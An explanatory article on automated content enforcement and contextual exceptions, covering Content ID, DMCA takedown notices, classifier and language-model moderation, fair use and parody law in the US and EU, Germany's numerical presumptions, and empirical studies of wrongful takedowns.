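# Automated enforcement and contextual exceptions: copyright filters, takedown notices, content moderation and language-model judges

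## How automated enforcement works and where exceptions come in

Automated enforcement uses software to find material that breaks a rule and to act on it, often before any person has looked. Online platforms use it against copyright infringement, terrorist propaganda, child abuse imagery, hate speech, nudity and spam. *Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) traces it back to the Usenet discussion boards, where in 1993 someone accidentally released a filter named Automated Retroactive Minimal Moderation. It became an industry after film studios and record labels pressed the new video sites to stop unlicensed copies. YouTube began testing monitoring software in 2006, and the media company Viacom sued YouTube in 2007. The software developed into Content ID, which now scans every upload.

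The case for automation rests largely on volume. In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand. Over the next 24 hours Facebook users tried to post the video at least 1.5 million times, and software blocked about 1.2 million of them. Human moderators could not have kept up. But a news programme might show a few seconds of the same footage, and Facebook has traditionally allowed terrorist imagery in reports by reputable news organisations and in posts that condemn the group responsible.

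That allowance is a contextual exception, a reason to leave up material that fits the wording of a rule because of its purpose, speaker, audience or surroundings. Over-removal is acting against material that the law or the platform's own policy allows, and under-removal is leaving violations up. Reducing one usually increases the other.

### Five steps, and a film review

Suppose a critic uploads a twelve-minute review of a new film to YouTube. The review includes a forty-second clip from the film, which the critic plays in order to criticize it in detail.

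Detection comes first. Content ID is open to copyright owners with exclusive rights to a substantial body of frequently uploaded work, according to YouTube's *How Content ID works*. The studio behind the film has already supplied a copy as a reference file. The software compares the review with this file and finds the forty seconds taken from the film. This result, called a match, establishes that the upload contains a known work but does not yet establish whether the use is lawful.

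Next the system applies a rule that the studio chose in advance. YouTube's *Best practices for references* explains that a rights holder can set its policy by the length or percentage of the upload that matches, by the share of the reference file that appears, and by whether the match is in the sound, the picture or both. The clip makes up 5.6 percent of the review and, if the film runs two hours, about 0.6 percent of the film. If the studio's policy covers any match longer than thirty seconds, the system then makes a claim, which is the studio's assertion of rights over the upload.

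The third step is the action. YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* lists three options: block the video, run advertisements on it for the owner's benefit, or track its viewing figures. The choice can differ by country. In this case, the studio has chosen to block the video. YouTube then notifies the critic by email, and the critic can begin the appeal by disputing the claim. The studio answers the dispute itself, without mediation by YouTube. If the studio rejects the dispute, the process can end in a formal removal request and a strike against the critic's account.

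The match was correct and the software applied the studio's policy accurately, but the review should have stayed up because it is criticism. Unless the studio had chosen to have a person check such matches, nobody considered why the clip was there until the critic complained.

### Three families of system

Other systems follow the same five steps, but different parties carry them out. They fall into three types, depending on how a case reaches them.

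Fingerprint-matching systems such as Content ID compare uploads with a database of known works. The software reduces each work to a hash, a short string of data that represents it. Cryptographic hashes, which security software uses, are little help here because changing one pixel of an image changes the whole string. Platforms therefore use perceptual hashes, which record features that a viewer or listener would notice, such as corners in a picture or frequencies over time in a recording. Similar inputs get similar hashes, so a cropped or recoloured copy still matches. Microsoft's PhotoDNA finds known child abuse images this way. *CaseLinker* (2026) points out that the method cannot detect material that nobody has hashed yet.

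Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), notice-driven removal begins when a rights holder sends a takedown notice, a formal request to remove or delist material. *Section 512 of Title 17* (U.S. Copyright Office) requires the sender to identify the work and the offending material, state a good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law authorises the use, and swear under penalty of perjury to be acting for the owner. The platform must promptly remove the material and tell the uploader. If the uploader replies with a counter-notice, the platform restores the material after ten to fourteen business days unless the sender has gone to court. A platform may choose not to follow this process, but it then loses its protection from damages over what its users post. *Algorithmic Enforcement of Copyright* (Homar, 2023) describes how, in practice, rights holders use software to find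 the uses and send the notices, and platforms use software to process them, although the statute seems written for people corresponding with one another.

Classifiers and language models assess the content itself, without a reference copy or a complaint. A classifier learns from labelled examples and scores each new item for each category, and a separate rule turns the scores into actions. The social network Bluesky publishes its moderation labels, and *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) used them to audit the system from outside. A commercial image classifier called Hive scores each picture, and fixed rules convert the scores into labels. For example, a self-harm score of 0.96 or higher brings a self-harm label. This cut-off is called a threshold, the estimated probability of a violation above which the system acts. Fixed thresholds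 are brittle, as *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) notes, because an image that scores just below the line goes unlabelled even when the violation is plain to a human reviewer. With a language-model judge, the operator gives a language model the case and a policy prompt, which contains the written rule and its exceptions, and asks for a verdict. The operator can therefore write exceptions in ordinary words, which is not possible with a hash database or a table of thresholds.

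### Three ways of being wrong

The critic's review was blocked because of a missed exception. The software identified the right work and the studio owned it, but the critic's use was lawful. Two other kinds of mistake can also get a video blocked.

One type of error is misidentification, where the software takes one thing for another. YouTube keeps karaoke recordings and other sound-alikes, which can easily be mistaken for other recordings, out of its reference database. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group and long-standing critic of Content ID, described an extreme case in its 2020 white paper *Unfiltered*. A ten-hour video of white noise drew a claim over less than one second of its sound, along with five other bad matches. Classifiers make similar mistakes. Singh and colleagues found that the posts Bluesky had labelled wrongly included body art that resembled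 self-harm.

The other is a claim made by someone with no right to the work. In October 2026 the musician Samantha Shokin found that YouTube had removed her own recording of "Bre Petrunko", a Bulgarian folk song in the public domain. A company called Media Nov Records had claimed it. Gault (2026), in *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell*, reports that Shokin filed two counterclaims and that YouTube rejected both, advising her to contact the copyright holder, although the song had none. Waugh (2026), in *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world*, reports that spurious DMCA requests have also led Google to drop thousands of articles from its search results.

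Honest rights holders can make invalid claims too. If a broadcaster submits a documentary containing public domain footage as a reference file, it will claim other people's uses of that footage unless it marks those segments for exclusion, as YouTube instructs. EFF points out that a creator who has paid to license a piece of music also triggers a match, because the database records who submitted a work but not who may use it.

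Better detection fixes misidentification but not empty claims or missed exceptions. A perfect matcher would still enforce a claim by someone who owned nothing, and it would still have matched the critic's clip. Gorwa and colleagues point out that finer fingerprints do not make Content ID any better at judging infringement. They may even make matters worse, because a matcher that can recognise five seconds of dialogue under a voice-over will find more quotations as well as more pirated copies. The remedy for empty claims is to check ownership and penalise claimants who get it wrong. To avoid missing exceptions, a person or a machine has to judge how the material is used.

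Most matches, however, do not miss an exception. Homar thinks it safe to assume that a vast number of uploads fall under no exception, especially entire films and songs posted unchanged. For those, a match is nearly enough to show infringement, and rights holders reasonably object to having to argue each case.

### The main exceptions

Fair use is the open-ended exception in US copyright law. The Copyright Act gives criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research as examples, and it requires courts to weigh four factors, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Fair Use Index* explains. The four factors apply to the film review as follows.

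1. **Purpose and character of the use.** Courts are more likely to favour noncommercial uses, and "transformative" ones, which add something new with a further purpose. The critic is commenting on the clip, which helps a good deal. Advertising on the channel counts against the critic, though it does not settle the matter.
2. **Nature of the copyrighted work.** Borrowing from a creative work is harder to defend than borrowing from a factual one. A feature film is creative, so this factor leans towards the studio.
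3. **Amount and substantiality of the portion used.** Forty seconds of a two-hour film is very little. But courts have ruled against small extracts that took the "heart" of a work, and a clip that gives away the ending might be one.
4. **Effect on the market for the work.** The concern is harm to the work's present or future market, for instance through lost sales. Hardly anyone will watch forty seconds of a film in place of the film.

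The critic would probably win, though no single factor decides the case. The Copyright Office warns that no set percentage of a work, or number of words or lines, is automatically safe. The studio's thirty-second setting measures part of one of the four fair use factors.

Parody exceptions cover a comedian who rewrites a hit song to mock the singer. In the United States, parody comes under fair use. The European Union has no general fair use rule, but its member states must provide an exception for caricature, parody or pastiche on large sharing platforms. Quotation is the most widely accepted exception, and nearly every copyright system has some form of it. It covers a teacher who puts a paragraph of a novel on screen to discuss its style. News reporting exceptions cover a local journalist who shows part of a recorded council meeting to report on a vote. However, these exceptions may not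 restrain people who send takedown notices. *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (Gedlu, 2026) reports that a federal court in Massachusetts recently ruled against the citizen journalists of Channel 781 News, holding that a sender's subjective belief in infringement is enough even if the belief is unreasonable. The article was written for EFF, which represents the journalists and plans to appeal.

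Rules about speech and images also have exceptions, which the platform usually writes. One is for quoting hateful material to condemn it, as when an anti-racism group posts a photograph of a racist leaflet. Similarly, activists posted videos of the Syrian civil war to document atrocities, and YouTube's automated systems removed thousands of them. Another exception is for reclaimed slurs, as when a gay man greets his friends with a word that would be abuse from a stranger. The text alone may not show that a slur is reclaimed, and Gorwa and colleagues observe that moderators usually cannot tell whether a speaker belongs to the group the word targets. The last common exception is for medical and educational images. A nudity classifier can correctly detect a bare breast in a photograph from a breastfeeding guide even when the exception allows the photograph.

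### Counting the errors

Arguments about over-removal often confuse two different error rates that share a name. For example, a filter might check 1,000 uploads, of which 50 break the rule.

| | System acts | System leaves up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Allowed | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that break the rule before any filtering, here 50 in 1,000, or 5 percent. Recall is the share of violations that the system flags, here 45 of 50, or 90 percent. Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations, here 45 of 64, or about 70 percent.

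The false positive rate is the share of *allowed items* that the system acts against, which is 19 of 950, or 2 percent. The wrongful share of actions is the share of *actions* that hit allowed items, which is 19 of 64, or about 30 percent. It equals 100 percent minus precision. A vendor can cite an error rate of 2 percent and a critic one of about 30 percent, and both describe this table correctly.

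The gap between them depends on the base rate. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the wrongful share of actions is

*f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *rb*].

If the base rate falls from 5 percent to 1 percent and the filter stays the same, the wrongful share rises from 30 percent to 69 percent. The filter is just as accurate on each kind of upload, but there are fewer violations to find and about the same number of lawful uploads.

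Real base rates can be that low. Singh and colleagues read 1,000 random Bluesky posts and judged 27 of them (2.7 percent) unsafe. Bluesky had labelled 6 of those 27, a recall of 22 percent, and none of the safe posts. Because the sample included only 27 unsafe posts, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 41 percent, but even at 41 percent, Bluesky would have left most unsafe posts unlabelled.

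To measure precision, the annotators needed a different sample, 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled. They agreed with 83.7 percent of those labels. The sample gave nine kinds of label equal weight, although Bluesky applies some far more often than others. Weighting each label by its actual frequency raises the figure to about 95 percent, mainly because the pornography label is by far the most common and the annotators agreed with it every time. They agreed with only 51 percent of the labels for rudeness. Nearly all the rude posts were replies, and the annotators read them without the surrounding conversation, so some of the apparent mistakes may have been the annotators' own. Counting missed exceptions is difficult for the same reason, because the person checking a decision needs at least as much context as the system should have had.

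## Sorting exceptions into those a machine can check and those that need judgment

Software can measure a clip's length to a fraction of a second, but the length alone does not show whether a critic used the clip to criticize the film. Most contextual exceptions depend on several questions, only some of which are easy to compute. Anyone automating an exception should therefore first separate these questions and decide which ones a machine can answer.

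### Where the answers lie

The builder first lists everything a careful person would need to know before granting the exception, then asks where each answer can be found.

An exception may depend on facts in the file, such as the length of a clip, the share of the original work it uses, or the presence of a listed word. Software can compute these directly. An exception may also depend on context, such as the caption, the channel or the conversation in which a post appears. Software can read these too, but only if the system collects them and passes them on with the file.

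Some exceptions depend on facts the system doesn't have. A license may exist only in somebody's contracts, a speaker's ethnicity or sexuality may appear nowhere on the platform, and harm to a work's market depends on what buyers would otherwise have done. A better model can't supply these facts, so either a person has to provide them or the system has to proceed without them.

The question may also call for a value judgment. If two reasonable people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about the answer, someone has to make that judgment, either a reviewer in each case or the policy's author in advance.

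| Where the answer lies | Film review | Parody song | Reclaimed slur |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the file | The clip lasts forty seconds of a twelve-minute review | The tune matches a hit song but the words differ | The post contains the word |
| In the surroundings | Title, channel, advertising | Title, comedy channel | The thread and the friends' replies |
| Outside the record | Any license, lost sales | Any license, lost sales | Whether the speaker belongs to the group |
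| Value judgment | Did the critic take more than the criticism needed? | Do the new words mock the original? | Is the greeting affectionate or demeaning? |

For the film review, a machine can gather most of the evidence. Content ID has already measured the clip, a transcript would show whether the critic discusses it, and the critic can tell the system about any license. A reviewer would mainly need to decide whether forty seconds was more than the criticism needed and whether the clip shows the most important part of the film. A system can only estimate the effect on the film's market, because nobody can observe a sale that never happened.

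The evidence in the parody song's file can mislead, because parodies typically set new words to an old tune, and so do cover versions in another language. To tell them apart, someone has to understand the joke, which often means knowing the song and the singer.

The exception for reclaimed slurs depends on whether the writer belongs to the group the word targets, which the platform probably does not know. The thread helps, since friends who answer a greeting with jokes probably did not take it as abuse. But recording users' sexuality or ethnicity to run a slur filter would create a serious privacy risk. The policy's author could instead base the exception on something visible, for example by allowing the word unless the writer uses it to insult someone. Moderators could apply that version more easily, but it would let outsiders use the word in a friendly tone, which some members of the group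 would not accept.

Exceptions also differ in how their conditions combine. In law, a rule settles a case by defined conditions, while a standard requires somebody to weigh the circumstances. *Algorithmic Fair Use* (Burk, 2019) gives the example of a US copyright rule that lets a nonprofit agricultural organization perform certain music at its annual fair. A program might check that exception with location data and event listings. The exception fails if any condition fails, so the program can start with the condition that is easiest to check. Fair use is a standard. A court can excuse a commercial use or a long one, so a program cannot stop early on the basis of any single measurement.

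### One speed limit, 52 programs

Programmers have to make choices even when every fact is a number. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues, showed this with speeding, which they chose because it looks easy to automate (Robohub, *We Robot Conference*, 2013). A driver who exceeds the limit is liable whatever the reason, so a program only has to compare the driver's speed with the limit.

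Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability* describes an experiment in which researchers used a sensor to record a late-model car's speed over an hour-long commute, then assigned 52 programmers, working separately, to automate enforcement of the speed limits. For the same drive, some programs issued no tickets, while another issued one for every sensor reading above the limit.

Much of that range came from a question that had never needed an answer in traffic law. An officer with a speed gun takes a reading and writes a ticket, but a sensor produces a continuous stream of readings. According to the paper, as quoted in Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), a programmer could treat each reading as a separate offense or treat a run of consecutive readings as one. Both approaches are consistent with the speed limit, but if a sensor takes one reading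 a second and a driver speeds for five minutes, the first produces 300 tickets and the second produces one.

One group of programmers worked from a design specification that had passed a legal review, and their results varied less but still varied. So a detailed specification helps, but its author has to foresee the questions programmers will face when writing the code.

Copyright filters involve the same kind of choice. Suppose the film critic had used four separate ten-second clips. A program could check each clip separately or add them up to forty seconds, and only the total would exceed the studio's thirty-second setting. The program can measure length from the file, but somebody has to decide what counts as one clip.

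### What US law requires of a sender

The main US case on fair use and takedown notices began when Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second home video on YouTube of her baby dancing to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy", which played faintly in the background. Universal Music sent a takedown notice, and Lenz sued under the part of the DMCA that penalizes misrepresentation in such notices. In September 2015 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a copyright holder must consider fair use before sending a notice. Tushnet (2015), in *Lenz v. Universal Music Corp.*, quotes the court's reasoning that a sender who doesn't may lack the good-faith belief that the statute requires.

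In its first opinion, the court also wrote that consideration of fair use need not be "searching or intensive" and that computer algorithms appeared to be a "valid and good faith middle ground" for handling large volumes of material. Davis Wright Tremaine's *9th Circuit Retcons Its "Dancing Baby" Fair-Use Decision and Creates More Confusion* (2016) explains that the court had in mind software making a first cut and people reviewing the small remainder. These remarks were dicta, comments that the decision did not depend on and that do not bind later courts. Universal had reviewed Lenz's video by hand.

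In March 2016 the court issued an amended opinion that kept the duty to consider fair use. Fish & Richardson's *Ninth Circuit Issues Amended Opinion in Dancing Baby DMCA Notice and Takedown* reports that the judges cut nearly two pages, including both remarks. The amended opinion therefore leaves open whether a program can fulfill that duty, and a rights holder who relies on software alone to send notices can no longer cite the first opinion for support. Burk reads the statute's phrase "good faith belief" as requiring a human decision, but the Ninth Circuit did not hold that it does.

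The duty is weaker than it sounds, because the sender's belief only has to be sincere, as in the Channel 781 News case. EFF, whose lawyers represented Lenz, argued that this standard leaves many victims of improper takedowns without a practical remedy. The court in *Lenz* did help later plaintiffs by holding that a victim can sue without showing a financial loss. But the case concerned takedown notices, and the studio sends no notice when Content ID blocks the film review automatically. *Lenz* would matter only if the dispute later led to a formal removal request.

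### What EU law requires of a platform

European law puts more of the burden on the platform. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large sharing platforms directly liable for infringing uploads. To avoid liability, a platform must, among other things, make its "best efforts" to keep out works that rights holders have identified. But Article 17(7) forbids platforms and rights holders from cooperating in a way that blocks lawful uploads, including those covered by an exception.

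Poland asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul the filtering duties as a violation of free expression. The court refused in April 2022 but interpreted the safeguards strictly, as summarized in its *Judgment in Case C-401/19 Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022). The judges accepted that, depending on the volume and type of uploads, platforms would in practice have to filter them automatically. Neither the EU institutions nor the governments supporting them could name an alternative at the hearing, according to the full judgment reproduced by the case-law site IPPT.

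The court held that a platform only has to make its best efforts to block infringing material, but that Article 17(7) requires it to actually keep lawful uploads available. A filter that might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful material, and so could block lawful uploads, is therefore incompatible with freedom of expression. The court added that a platform cannot be required to block material if it would have to make an independent assessment of the content and any exceptions to find it unlawful.

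This fits the sorting procedure well. If someone uploads a whole film unchanged, the platform can usually conclude from the match that the upload infringes. For the film review, the platform would have to judge the critic's purpose and the amount used, and the court said platforms need not make that kind of assessment. No real filter separates lawful from unlawful uploads perfectly, but the court did not specify an acceptable error rate and left the mechanics to the member states. If a platform blocks an upload, the user has a right to complain and to have a person review the decision.

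A later ruling shows how much judgment an exception can require even when the copied piece is tiny. In 1997 the producers of the song "Nur mir" looped about two seconds of rhythm from a 1977 track by the German band Kraftwerk, and the parties have been in court for more than twenty years. In April 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the exception for pastiche. Its press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for 'pastiche'* (2026), excludes hidden imitation and defines pastiche as a creation that evokes an existing work, differs noticeably from it, and uses some of its characteristic elements in a recognizable artistic or creative dialogue.

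The court also held that nobody has to prove what the artist intended; it is enough that a person familiar with the original would recognize the pastiche. The exception therefore depends on the work itself and how an informed listener would hear it. A machine could at least attempt to recognize a pastiche as that listener would. But Wolters Kluwer's *All you need is dialogue* calls the dialogue test open-ended and dependent on the facts, and notes that the quotation exception still requires a specific purpose. The German courts must now decide whether "Nur mir" passes, and a two-second match is almost no help in deciding that.

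### Germany's numerical presumption

By mid-2021 few member states had implemented Article 17, and according to *Germany attempts to square the circle in its implementation of Article 17* (Reda and Selinger, 2021), those that had done so mostly repeated its wording. Germany instead wrote numerical criteria into its Copyright Service Providers Act (*Urheberrechts-Diensteanbieter-Gesetz*, 2021, reproduced by the music-rights society GEMA), which took effect that August. The Act requires platforms to presume that certain uses are lawful and to keep them online during any dispute.

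An upload qualifies if it contains less than half of the other person's work, combines the borrowed part with other content, and is either a "minor use" or one that the uploader has flagged as legally permitted. Images are exempt from the half-of-the-work limit. A use is minor if it is noncommercial or earns only insignificant income, and if it stays within these limits:

- up to 15 seconds of a film or other moving images
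- up to 15 seconds of an audio track
- up to 160 characters of a text
- up to 125 kilobytes of a photograph or graphic

When a filter finds a match that qualifies, the platform leaves the upload online and informs the rights holder immediately. If the rights holder complains, an impartial person must decide within a week. The platform also pays the author for presumed uses. If an upload exceeds the limits for minor uses, the platform must tell the uploader about the rights holder's request and let them flag the use as permitted before it blocks the upload. When a filter catches material that is already online, the uploader has 48 hours to respond before the platform may block it.

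The forty-second clip in the film review is too long to be a minor use. But it is far less than half the film, and the critic has added commentary, so flagging the clip would keep the review online. The presumption probably would not cover the parody song. If the song uses the entire tune, it contains more than half of the musical work and does not qualify, regardless of its quality as a parody. The comedian could still win under the parody exception, but the song might be offline in the meantime.

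Using fixed numbers makes decisions less accurate but faster and more predictable. A program can check the numbers in milliseconds, and an uploader can check them before posting. Under an ordinary filter, the critic's video is down until someone decides the dispute, but under the German presumption it stays up while the studio waits. Reda and Selinger credit the law with a robust minimum of protection for parody, remix and quotation.

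The numerical limits can't distinguish uses by purpose, since a fifteen-second clip with a caption may be criticism or a plain repost. The image limit is particularly crude, because file size depends on compression as well as on how much of the picture is shown. Reda and Selinger object that the half-of-the-work limit excludes some lawful uses, such as quoting a whole short text, and that the presumption does not protect people from false ownership claims. The Act deals with such claims only afterwards, through suspensions for repeat offenders and damages from those who make false claims deliberately or carelessly.

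Rights holders, by contrast, worry that fifteen seconds of a match may include the winning goal. The Act lets them opt out of the presumption for films and live broadcasts until the first showing ends. A "trusted" rights holder can also demand that an upload be blocked immediately if a person has checked it and leaving it up would seriously harm the work's commercial value. Rights holders who repeatedly misuse this power lose it for a time, and uploaders who repeatedly flag infringing uploads as lawful temporarily lose the ability to flag.

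### Whether to code fair use at all

Germany's limits determine only what happens while a dispute continues. Coding fair use itself would be more ambitious, because the program would estimate whether a use is lawful. Elkin-Koren, who wrote *Fair Use by Design* (2017), is a leading advocate of the idea. The practical argument is that software already decides most copyright disputes before they reach a court, and software with no fair use check treats a quotation and a pirated copy alike. As Burk recounts, Elkin-Koren suggests that an algorithm might learn from past fair use decisions, with people overseeing automated removals. Studies of US court rulings give the idea some support, because they find that fair use outcomes follow patterns. But there are only hundreds of reported cases to learn from, and the circumstances of a use are harder to represent as data than the pixels of a photograph.

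Burk doubts that a programmed version of fair use would still be fair use. A programmer can measure what share of a work someone took, but has to decide how much weight to give it. To estimate market harm, the programmer needs a model of the market. Engineers would make these choices in place of judges, and they would probably work for platforms or rights holders, because users rarely have the money to build such systems. The law would also keep changing. Judges developed transformative use after Congress put the four factors in the statute in 1976, and a program built before that change would have missed it.

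Burk's main concern is that people would come to treat the program's answer as the law. Something similar happened after educators and publishers agreed on guidelines for classroom photocopying in 1976. The guidelines were a promise not to object to small amounts of copying, such as 250 words from a longer poem, or a prose excerpt of up to 1,000 words or a tenth of the work, whichever was less. Congress never enacted them, and teachers were probably entitled to copy more. But many people came to treat the limits as the most they could copy. Employers told staff to stay within them, copyright owners cited them in court as the boundary of fair use, and some judges adopted them.

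Burk also cites Tony Zhou, who made video essays about film. Zhou spent about a week uploading private test clips to learn what YouTube's software would flag, then chose clip lengths, reordered shots and mixed sound to avoid being flagged. This is good evidence that creators adapt to filters, but weaker evidence against coding fair use into them, because the software Zhou was avoiding did not take fair use into account. Creators may distort their work at least as much when a filter has no exceptions.

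Burk accepts that leaving fair use out of automated enforcement has a serious drawback, since the exception would then survive only for people who can afford to litigate. Supporters of coding it in would rather have a rough and biased exception than none. Burk and Julie Cohen suggested in 2001 that copy-protection software might include some minimal allowances, but Burk has since become wary of the idea because he fears that the rough version would replace the real exception.

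Human oversight only partly answers the objection. Burk argues that people would have to review every decision to catch both wrongful removals and wrongful approvals, which would cancel the savings from automation. That is true if the aim is to correct every error. But reviewers can estimate how often a system errs from a random sample, and a dispute process can send them many of the cases that matter most to the parties.

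The history of the classroom guidelines suggests that numbers should play a more limited role. A system can leave an upload alone because the clip is short, but it should not treat a longer clip as proof of infringement. The German law follows this approach. Its drafters first planned a full copyright exception, then settled on a presumption of lawfulness that the rights holder can challenge. Uploaders may still come to treat fifteen seconds as the legal maximum. Researchers could test Burk's prediction by checking whether people in Germany have begun to cut their clips to that length.

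## Counting wrongful removals under copyright takedown notices

Takedown notices are easier to study than most automated enforcement because Google and a few other companies give copies of the notices they receive to Lumen, a public archive where anyone can read them and check what they targeted. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield interviewed platforms and senders, and a team of reviewers examined more than 3,500 of the archived requests. News coverage focused on the finding that nearly 30 percent of these requests were questionable. The share of removals that were wrongful could be different, depending partly on how notices are sent and processed.

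### From the sender's software to the platform's

Suppose the film critic also posts the review on a personal website. The studio has hired an enforcement agent, a company that looks for infringing copies and sends takedown notices for rights holders. The agent's software searches the web for the film's title and finds the critic's page. This test is cruder than Content ID's because the software may match only a title or artist's name, without comparing the recordings.

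The agent may have narrowed its search terms to avoid reviews and parodies, as senders told Urban and colleagues they do. One sender has a person classify each site first, then gives less scrutiny to pages on sites "dedicated to infringement" and more to fan sites. If the software still flags the critic's page, it adds the address to a notice that may list thousands of others. Each address counts as a separate request. In 2012 Google received 441,370 notices containing more than 54 million requests.

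At Google, a web form rejects notices that lack required details such as an email address. Regular senders with a good record can submit notices in bulk through the Trusted Copyright Removal Program. Software then does most of the processing, and the critic's page disappears from the search results but stays online. US law does not require a search engine to tell the critic, who may notice only that fewer people visit.

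The researchers interviewed 29 online services and six major senders of notices. Most of the services still received few enough notices for people to read them, and nine received fewer than 100 a year. In 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, received 21 requests and rejected 76 percent of them, and the discussion site Reddit received 176 and rejected 62 percent. Large volumes of automated notices go mainly to search, music and video services. Rights holders use software there because pirate sites copy one another and change their links faster than anyone could track by hand.

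### Why removal is the cheap choice

A platform that leaves material up after a valid notice risks losing the DMCA's safe harbor, which protects it from damages, and can then owe up to $150,000 per infringed work. A wrongful removal costs the platform very little, because its terms of service usually limit what users can recover. The sender also risks little, since a victim can recover only proven losses, and only if the sender knowingly misrepresented the facts.

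Suppose a platform is 95 percent sure that an upload is lawful. A 5 percent chance of paying $150,000 is an expected loss of $7,500, far more than one post is likely to earn. The actual expected loss is smaller, because the rights holder may never sue and a court may award much less, but even a small fraction of $7,500 would favor removal.

The interviews are consistent with this calculation. One service described leaving disputed material up as "betting the company", and four removed everything senders asked them to. Another sometimes asks a sender to withdraw a notice when the upload looks like fair use, but removes the upload if the sender refuses. Users can file a counter-notice, but hardly any do. The *Lenz* decision requires the sender, not the platform, to consider fair use, so it gives the platform no reason to check.

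Platforms have an interest in saying they are forced to remove material, and the researchers did not interview anyone whose material had been removed. Experiments give some independent support. In their review of takedown research, Erickson and Kretschmer describe a 2004 test in which Ahlert and colleagues posted non-infringing web pages and then sent notices against them. The service providers removed the material in nearly all cases. Fiala and Husovec reproduced the incentives of the notice system in a 2018 experiment. Providers again removed too much, and creators tended not to dispute the decisions.

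### What the reviewers found in 1,826 requests

For the main count, Urban and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,826 requests from the about 108 million that Lumen received between May and October 2013. Law students and the researchers checked the sample by hand. Agents had sent 92 percent of these requests, mostly for the music, pornography and film industries. More than two-thirds targeted sites for finding or sharing files.

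The reviewers had doubts about the validity of 28.4 percent of the requests. Urban and colleagues published an updated version in 2017 with two new appendices and minor corrections. The main problems are listed below, and their shares overlap because some requests had more than one.

| Problem | Share of requests | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| The link led to a different work | 4.2% | 77 |
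| The notice did not meet the legal requirements | 15.4% | 281 |
| The use might have been fair | 7.3% | 133 |
| The complaint was not about copyright | 2.3% | 42 |

Most of the requests that identified the wrong work seem to have come from searches for common words. BPI, the British record industry's association, sent a request about the singer Usher that pointed to the film *The House of Usher*. An agent protecting the HBO series *Girls* listed an episode of *New Girl*. These mistakes are less harmful than they look, because a pirated episode of *New Girl* still infringes somebody's copyright, even if it isn't HBO's.

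Most of the defective notices were unclear about either the material to be removed or the original work. In 10.6 percent of all requests, the reviewers had trouble finding the material, usually because the link led to a page of search results. One such link, in a request on behalf of Microsoft, went to the 397th page of results, which listed *Extreme Makeover: Home Edition* but nothing by Microsoft. In another 4.6 percent, the sender had not adequately identified the original work, even though the reviewers accepted any title or description, however vague.

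Only the possible fair uses involve contextual exceptions. Most were remixes, mashups (which combine several recordings) and cover versions. The rest included ringtones, short extracts and material that seemed to be for teaching. If the sample is representative, about 8 million of the 108 million requests raised a fair use question.

Some faulty requests could not have removed anything lawful. For example, MarkMonitor/DtecNet, a large enforcement agent, sent 57,555 requests targeting four file-sharing sites that had shut down in 2012. These requests show that nobody was checking the agent's list of targets.

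### Notices that people send themselves

Google Image Search received a tiny fraction of the requests, so the researchers drew a separate sample of 1,732 from that service. Individuals and small businesses had sent most of these, apparently by hand. The reviewers questioned 70.2 percent of them, a much higher share than for the automated requests.

One woman in Sweden, whom the researchers call Ella Miller, sent 52.9 percent of the requests in the sample. She was mostly trying to remove forum posts she considered defamatory or threatening, and none of her requests was a proper copyright complaint. Of the other requests, 36.8 percent were questionable. Some senders wanted photographs removed for privacy reasons. Others appeared in a picture but had probably not taken it, and copyright normally belongs to the photographer.

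Possible fair use came up in 11.6 percent of the requests from people other than Miller, and more than half of those targeted news sites. Individuals tend to complain about blogs, social media and news, where quotation and comment are common, while the large agents concentrate on pirate sites. A filter tuned on the agents' notices may therefore miss many of the exceptions that matter in notices from individuals.

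Google removed 58.8 percent of the image links that senders complained about, and 70.2 percent of requests were questionable. These shares add up to 129 percent, so if they cover the same requests, at least 29 percent of requests were both questionable and successful, and at least 49 percent of removals followed a questionable request. Google also refused many requests, so its screening caught some of the problems.

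### The critics' case

In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Notice and Takedown Debate*, Madigan and Hartline (2016) argue that the study by Urban and colleagues is too narrow to justify changing the law. Google's main search engine received 99.8 percent of the requests in the Lumen data, and dropping a link from search results does not remove the page itself. The data included no notices to YouTube or Facebook, where people post their own videos. Urban and colleagues agree that the results "cannot be extrapolated to the entire world of notice sending", but they recommend reforms for the whole system, supported partly by their interviews.

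Madigan and Hartline also object that a questionable request may be valid. A remix is not automatically fair use, and a badly written notice may still identify a pirated album. They add that Google complied with 97.5 percent of takedown requests. This is weak evidence that the requests were valid, because a platform trying to avoid liability will also comply with bad ones.

A post on Nova Southeastern University's copyright blog, *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection From Small Copyright Owners*, complains that the researchers counted clerical errors alongside abuse. It also argues that cover versions need a license and that remixes should be presumed to need permission. Accepting that argument could reduce the 7.3 percent considerably, since covers and remixes were among the most common uses in that group. The post also objects to the study's funding. Urban and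 colleagues disclosed that Google helped fund the work and stated that the company neither directed it nor reviewed it before publication.

The post's criticism of the sample is less convincing. Seven million is the top of the researchers' range for requests aimed at the wrong work, which starts at 2 million, and not the size of the possible error, as the post suggests. The range is that wide because the researchers applied the same cautious margin of error, 2.29 percentage points, to every result. A margin calculated for this result, a 4.2 percent share, narrows the range to about 3.6 to 5.5 million. A random sample of 1,826 requests is large enough for this purpose, and deciding how to classify each request is the harder problem.

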